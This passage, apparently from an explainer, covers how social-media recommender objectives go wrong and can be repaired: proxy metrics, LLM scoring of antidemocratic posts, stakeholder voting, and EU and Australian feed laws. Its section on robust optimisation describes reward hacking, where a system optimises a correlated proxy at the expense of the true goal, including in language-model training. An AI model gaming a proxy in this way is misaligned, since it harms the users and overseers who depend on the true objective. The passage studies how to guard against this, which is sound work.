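| 2 | Engagement quality and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

From (4, 4, 4, 7.21), the same method reaches 20 in three rounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method converges to the best state if the attributes don't have increasing returns. Otherwise it could stop at a state that only a larger change would improve.

The method requires the proxy to include every attribute at some point, including community well-being. In the model, the designer can include any attribute, though not all of them at once. On a real platform, the company may be unable to include well-being at all. If it could still hold well-being at 7 and rotate the other three attributes, they would each reach 4.12, for a true utility of 19.37, compared with 17.32 without that protection.

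### Scoring posts for a social value

Several researchers have tried to make social values measurable for individual posts. Bernstein and colleagues describe four steps: choose a concept that social scientists already know how to measure, build a model that follows the instructions for measuring it, check the model against human judgements, and add its scores to the ranking.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) carried out these steps for antidemocratic attitudes in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. Their eight signs, which Piccardi and colleagues later used on X, included partisan animosity and support for political violence. GPT-4 rated each post from 1 to 3 on each sign, so the total ranged from 8 to 24.

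A platform could subtract a penalty based on this total from a post's usual score. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose it is 0.02 for each point above 8. The filmed quarrel from the first example, which scored 0.40 when comments had a weight of 5, would drop to 0.16 if its total were 20. The woodworking lesson, with a total of 8, would keep its score of 0.30 and rank first.

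Jia and colleagues first tested the idea with human ratings. They showed different versions of a 60-post feed (Stanford HAI, *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values*, 2024) to 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Moving antidemocratic posts down the feed reduced animosity towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with ranking by engagement, and replacing the posts reduced it by 0.20. Warnings on the posts didn't reduce animosity overall and made people more worried about freedom of speech. None of the versions changed support for undemocratic practices.

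GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. In a second experiment with 558 people, moving posts down according to GPT-4's scores again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations. People spent about as long on this feed as on the one ranked by engagement (326 seconds versus 318), but individual times varied so much that an experiment of this size could easily have missed a 10% difference. People reading a prepared feed for a study may also behave differently from people who can close the app.

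Some of the ratings behind the total were poor. On support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 matched the human rating for 72.5% of posts. Human raters had given 99% of the posts the lowest score, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched 99%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the instructions were also incomplete. They assigned a 3 to posts that supported undemocratic practices, insulted opponents and were emotional or exaggerated, and a 2 to posts with only insults or emotion. They included no rating for a calm, polite post in favour of cancelling an election. If a platform ranked by this score, writers could learn to make the same argument politely.

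Bernstein and colleagues warn that an algorithm can exploit gaps between a value and its measure. They want platforms to monitor effects on users and society broadly after adding a value.

The approach has also worked on live feeds. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, moving posts down cut people's exposure to such content by 91% and made their feelings towards the other party about 2 degrees warmer, compared with 5.5 points in Jia and colleagues' second experiment, which measured the effect of a single prepared feed. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship made the team careful not to remove posts. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts, but Stray and colleagues found a reduction in polarisation in a much longer trial.

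Other values can be added to a feed in the same way. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the basic human values in tweets, then re-ranked people's own feeds by a chosen value. Participants could tell these feeds from X's usual one more often than chance. This shows that the re-ranking noticeably changes what people see, but it doesn't establish whether they benefit.

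A language model can also re-rank posts directly from a written goal. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) gave three models the same prompt with a socially aligned objective and observed the same pattern in all three. Its tests show which cue a model follows when a post's topic and partisanship conflict, but not why. Anyone with the formula for a weighted sum can see how much relevance the platform gives up for a social goal. A model given a written goal makes that trade-off internally, so the platform has to infer it from experiments.

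Platforms have also improved omitted attributes by adding signals that correlate with them but don't measure them directly. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to "worth your time" when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it added predictions of whether people would dislike a post, using negative feedback such as clicks on the X in its corner, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both tests, also describe a common view among platforms that posts tend to be better if people with different views engage with them. This view underlies the promotion of bridging content, which people on different sides of a divide value.

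### Optimising a proxy that is only correlated

A proxy's correlation with the true goal can break down when the system optimises hard for the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes a way to limit the damage. It assumes that the designer knows how strongly the two correlate under an existing policy, such as the current feed. Many possible goals have that correlation, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

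For a feed that makes one choice at a time, the smallest possible change in true value is:

guaranteed change = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(S − G²)

Here r is the correlation, and G is how much the new feed raises the proxy, in standard deviations. S measures how much the mix of posts changes. To calculate it, we divide the square of each post type's new share by its current share, add up the results and subtract 1.

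Suppose the current feed has equal numbers of four kinds of post, with evenly spaced engagement scores. One new feed shows only the most engaging kind. A less extreme one gives the four kinds 50%, 33%, 17% and 0% of the feed, from most to least engaging. The results below are in standard deviations and are not from the paper.

| New feed | Rise in the proxy | Guaranteed change if r = 0.5 | If r = 0.7 | If r = 0.9 |
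|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most engaging kind | 1.34 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Milder mix | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

When the correlation between the proxy and true value is 0.5, the extreme feed raises engagement much more than the milder mix, but it could leave the designer worse off than the current feed. The milder mix changes the share of each kind of content in proportion to its score, so true value must rise along with the proxy, by an amount that depends only on the correlation. When the correlation is 0.9, the extreme feed guarantees more true value than the milder mix.

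Liu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and watering tomatoes) and on training a language model. None of the tests involved a recommender, but the pandemic test resembles the four-attribute example because its proxy leaves out political costs that are part of the true goal. Their method did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalises any departure from the existing policy, and it remained competitive on the true goal.

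Another version assumes the true goal is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It did best when that assumption held, but its performance dropped when the goal included features it hadn't seen in training. The general version's performance dropped very little in that case. A designer who suspects the list of attributes is incomplete should probably prefer the general version.

Both versions need a value for r in advance, and the guarantee holds only if that value is right. To estimate it, a company would have to measure the true goal for a sample of posts, perhaps with surveys. If the correlation were only 0.2, the guaranteed gain from the milder mix would shrink to 0.15 standard deviations. The method also guarantees nothing for kinds of posts that the current feed never shows, because the correlation contains no information about them. These include the posts that people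 will start writing once the new ranking rewards them.

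## Who decides which attributes count?

The remedies so far assume one designer with settled values, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. But a real feed affects at least five groups: the company, advertisers, creators, users and people who never open the app.

These groups differ in more than the weights they put on the four attributes. Advertisers pay the ad revenue, so they would prefer less of it for the same amount of attention, which breaks the model's rule that more of every attribute is better. Creators care mainly about how many people see their own posts, which isn't one of the four attributes, and when one creator takes the top place in a feed, another loses it. A person without an account gets nothing from engagement quality but may still be affected by community well-being, for example if neighbours in their town have stopped speaking after a quarrel online.

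### Two parties with different best feeds

Suppose a company gives revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, while the residents of a town give them 1, 2, 2 and 4. Under the usual sum-of-squares resource constraint, each party's best feed has attributes in proportion to that party's weights.

| Feed | Value to the company | Value to the residents |
|---|---|---|
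| The original feed, (1, 1, 7, 7) | 27 | 45 |
| The company's best, (8, 4, 4, 2) | 50 | 32 |
| The residents' best, (2, 4, 4, 8) | 32 | 50 |
| Best for the two sets of weights added together, (5.5, 4.4, 4.4, 5.5) | 45.3 | 45.3 |

A recommender that perfectly maximises the company's valuation accounts for everything the company cares about, but leaves the residents 13 points worse off than the original feed did. The compromise in the last row gives each party 91% of the most it could get. Each party gives up so little because the squared constraint favours balance.

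Adding up weights also rewards exaggeration. If the company doubled all its weights and the residents reported theirs honestly, the company's value would rise to 48.0 and the residents' would fall to 41.5, even though doubling the weights doesn't change what the company wants. Scaling everyone's weights to the same total would prevent this form of exaggeration, but it would also treat an advertiser as having as much at stake as someone driven offline by harassment.

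### The company's choice

At present, the company that runs the recommender usually decides. Maximising what people click, like and share this quarter "aligns well with the business interests" of ad-funded platforms, according to *Better Feeds*, as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Cooper and Arnao argue that weak competition strengthens this incentive. People join a network because others already use it, and they may stay while their friends do, even if they prefer a rival's design.

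Suppose a change to the feed raises ad revenue per user by 3% but annoys people. If a good alternative exists and 5% of users leave, revenue falls by about 2% (1.03 × 0.95 ≈ 0.98). If only 1% leave because everyone they know is on the platform, revenue rises by about 2%.

Platforms argue that satisfied users come back and see more ads, so a company that looks far enough ahead has a commercial reason to care about satisfaction. Facebook's two-year test without most quality terms supports this argument. According to Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out*, DIGI, a lobby group that represents Meta, TikTok and Snapchat in Australia, also says recommenders help people find news and entertainment and connect shoppers with small businesses. But the commercial argument covers only attributes that affect how much people use the platform or what advertisers pay, and harm to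 people without accounts may affect neither.

TikTok is a difficult case for Cooper and Arnao because it broke into the market with a feed that didn't depend on who a person's friends were. They reply that TikTok found a better way to maximise engagement and its rivals copied it. They write that consumers see "a sea of potato chip vendors" with few salad bars. They therefore concede that a new competitor may have the same objective as existing companies.

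The policies they list that separate the feed from the network therefore look more promising than antitrust cases alone. Interoperability would let people on different platforms reach one another, and middleware is outside software that ranks a platform's posts on the user's behalf. With either, people could leave a feed without losing touch with their friends. But the middleware companies would still need an income, and if it came from ads, they would face the same temptation.

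### Giving users the choice

Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people the topics the system has inferred from their activity and lets them change the list. Meta began testing it on Reels, its short-video feed, in October 2025 and announced its extension to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). In October Facebook added a chatbot prompt where people can type what they want to see. It may also ask people who tap "Not interested" what they disliked (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

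As Hutchinson describes them, these controls mainly change topics. Someone who removes politics and adds woodworking will see more woodworking, but the system can still put the woodworking video with the most predicted comments first. The company still controls the weights and the metric it uses to choose which version of the feed to launch. Facebook's prompt might change more than topics, since a person can ask for fewer posts that start quarrels, but that would help only if the software can recognise such posts.

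A research system by Kolluri and colleagues lets people change the objective itself. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models score posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and people use the scores to re-rank their own feeds in real time. Two people with the same posts and the same predicted clicks can then see the posts in a different order because they want different things. Re-ranking can't add posts that the platform didn't select for them.

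Supporters of user controls say that people know their own aims better than a company does, and that with such controls nobody has to agree on what makes a good feed. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), argues that more control over what algorithms show can protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. Critics can point out that only a few percent of users use the existing controls for hiding posts. People may also not notice how ranking affects their choices. Chan and colleagues showed 585 people screenshots of a popular Reddit feed and asked which posts they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%, but participants rarely named position as a reason. Choosing from a screenshot differs from scrolling, but the result suggests that users could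 have trouble telling when their settings are wrong.

Individual choice works worst for community well-being. Suppose 100 residents of a town each choose between a calm feed and a quarrelsome one. The quarrelsome feed gives its user 1 point of enjoyment, but it makes that person nastier, which lowers the well-being of each of the 100 residents by 0.03 points. Anyone who switches gains 0.97 points, so everyone has a reason to switch. If they all do, each resident gains 1 point and loses 3. Residents can't fix this by changing their own settings, because nearly all the harm comes from other people's feeds. The same residents might well vote to keep the calm feed if the result applied to everyone.

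### Letting the affected groups vote

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried a collective procedure in 2019 with a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to local organisations. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients helped build models of their own views, for instance by choosing between pairs of organisations that could receive a donation. For each donation, every person's model ranked the candidate organisations, so the participants didn't have to meet. The software then combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it.

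A platform could hold the same kind of vote on its feed. Suppose the company, the residents, and a group of users with weights of 2, 4, 3 and 1 each have one vote. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1.

| Feed | Company | Residents | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 4, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 4, 4, 8) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The balanced feed wins, although only the users rank it first. If the company had three votes, its favourite would win by 7 points to 6, so somebody has to settle the voting shares beforehand. In Lee's project, the participants set the shares and gave the largest to the charity's staff. The company could also force a three-way tie by ranking the balanced feed last, against its real preferences.

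This approach gives people without accounts a say, which a settings page can't do. It also makes the trade-offs explicit before anyone knows which posts will benefit. But a platform would have to let a tiny sample speak for billions, whereas a food charity can consult people who know its work. The models may be wrong about the views of the people they represent, who might never find out. The company would still choose which feeds to put to a vote, and an attribute that nobody thought to ask about would still be left out.

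### European law

Governments can make companies consider attributes they would otherwise neglect. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. They must assess the serious risks their systems create every year, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and mental health, which covers much of what the four-attribute example calls community well-being, but the law doesn't set how much weight any of these should have relative to revenue.

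A feed without profiling need not be chronological. In 2023 TikTok said its non-profiled feed would show popular local and global videos, and it described its chronological feeds separately, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. A feed of popular videos still rewards engagement, but the engagement is that of all users rather than one person.

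This year the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms, turned to the design of feeds:

- In February it found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.
- In July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram and wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features it objected to.
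- On November 6 it found fault with TikTok's recommender itself. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them the For You feed shows, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

All these findings are preliminary. TikTok called the February one "categorically false" and promised to challenge it. A fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

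An advantage of the DSA's approach is that it makes the company, which knows its own system best, look for harms before a regulator has to name them. But the company also writes the assessment, and measures of well-being are noisy enough that it may easily miss a problem it doesn't want to find.

### Australia's new law

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). Hutchinson had described the September proposal as a move to chronological feeds (*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, 2026). The government promised a looser rule, under which platforms must ask users whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or show the friends and creators they follow (Albanese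 and Wells, *My feed, My Way*).

GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the posts open. The government is consulting on the detailed rules. Unless they prohibit it, a platform could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, with the same weights as before. The user's choice would then change which posts are eligible for the feed, but not the objective used to rank them. Even truly chronological feeds had mixed effects in the trials.

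The broader duty of care, which takes effect in a year, could do more to change the objective. It requires annual written risk assessments (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The September draft named recommender systems among the design features that can negatively affect behaviour (Lander & Rogers, *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If a company estimates a one-in-five chance of paying the full 5%, the expected cost is 1% of turnover, so a harmful change that raised revenue by 2% would still be profitable. The Greens also obtained a right for users to sue, which should raise the company's expected cost (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

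Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the choice of feed is about "giving people control", rather than giving it to the government. Most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off by default, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, presumably because people tend to keep the default. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promises to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The Liberal Party of Australia also objected, in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, that the draft gave the communications minister too much power. The American ambassador argues that vaguely defined harms and large fines will push platforms to remove lawful speech.

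The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) made the opposite complaint. It found little in the draft to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the DSA. Both complaints have some merit, and fixing one would make the other worse. Extending the duty to democracy would give regulators more influence over political posts, but limiting it to serious harm leaves out much of community well-being.

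### Making the objective public

The *Better Feeds* report recommends laws that would leave more of the choice to users. Companies would disclose the data and weights behind their recommendations and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Users could choose among several feeds, including at least one designed for their long-term benefit, which would be the default for children. Companies would also publish results from the year-long comparison groups described earlier.

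These rules would reveal the metric used to choose the weights, which neither Meta's topic controls nor Australia's choice of feed does. No official would have to decide which posts are harmful. But publishing the weights lets spammers and quarrelsome politicians see exactly what to aim for. "Long-term benefit" also means benefit to the user, and the company would probably design the measure of it. People without accounts would still have no feed to choose.
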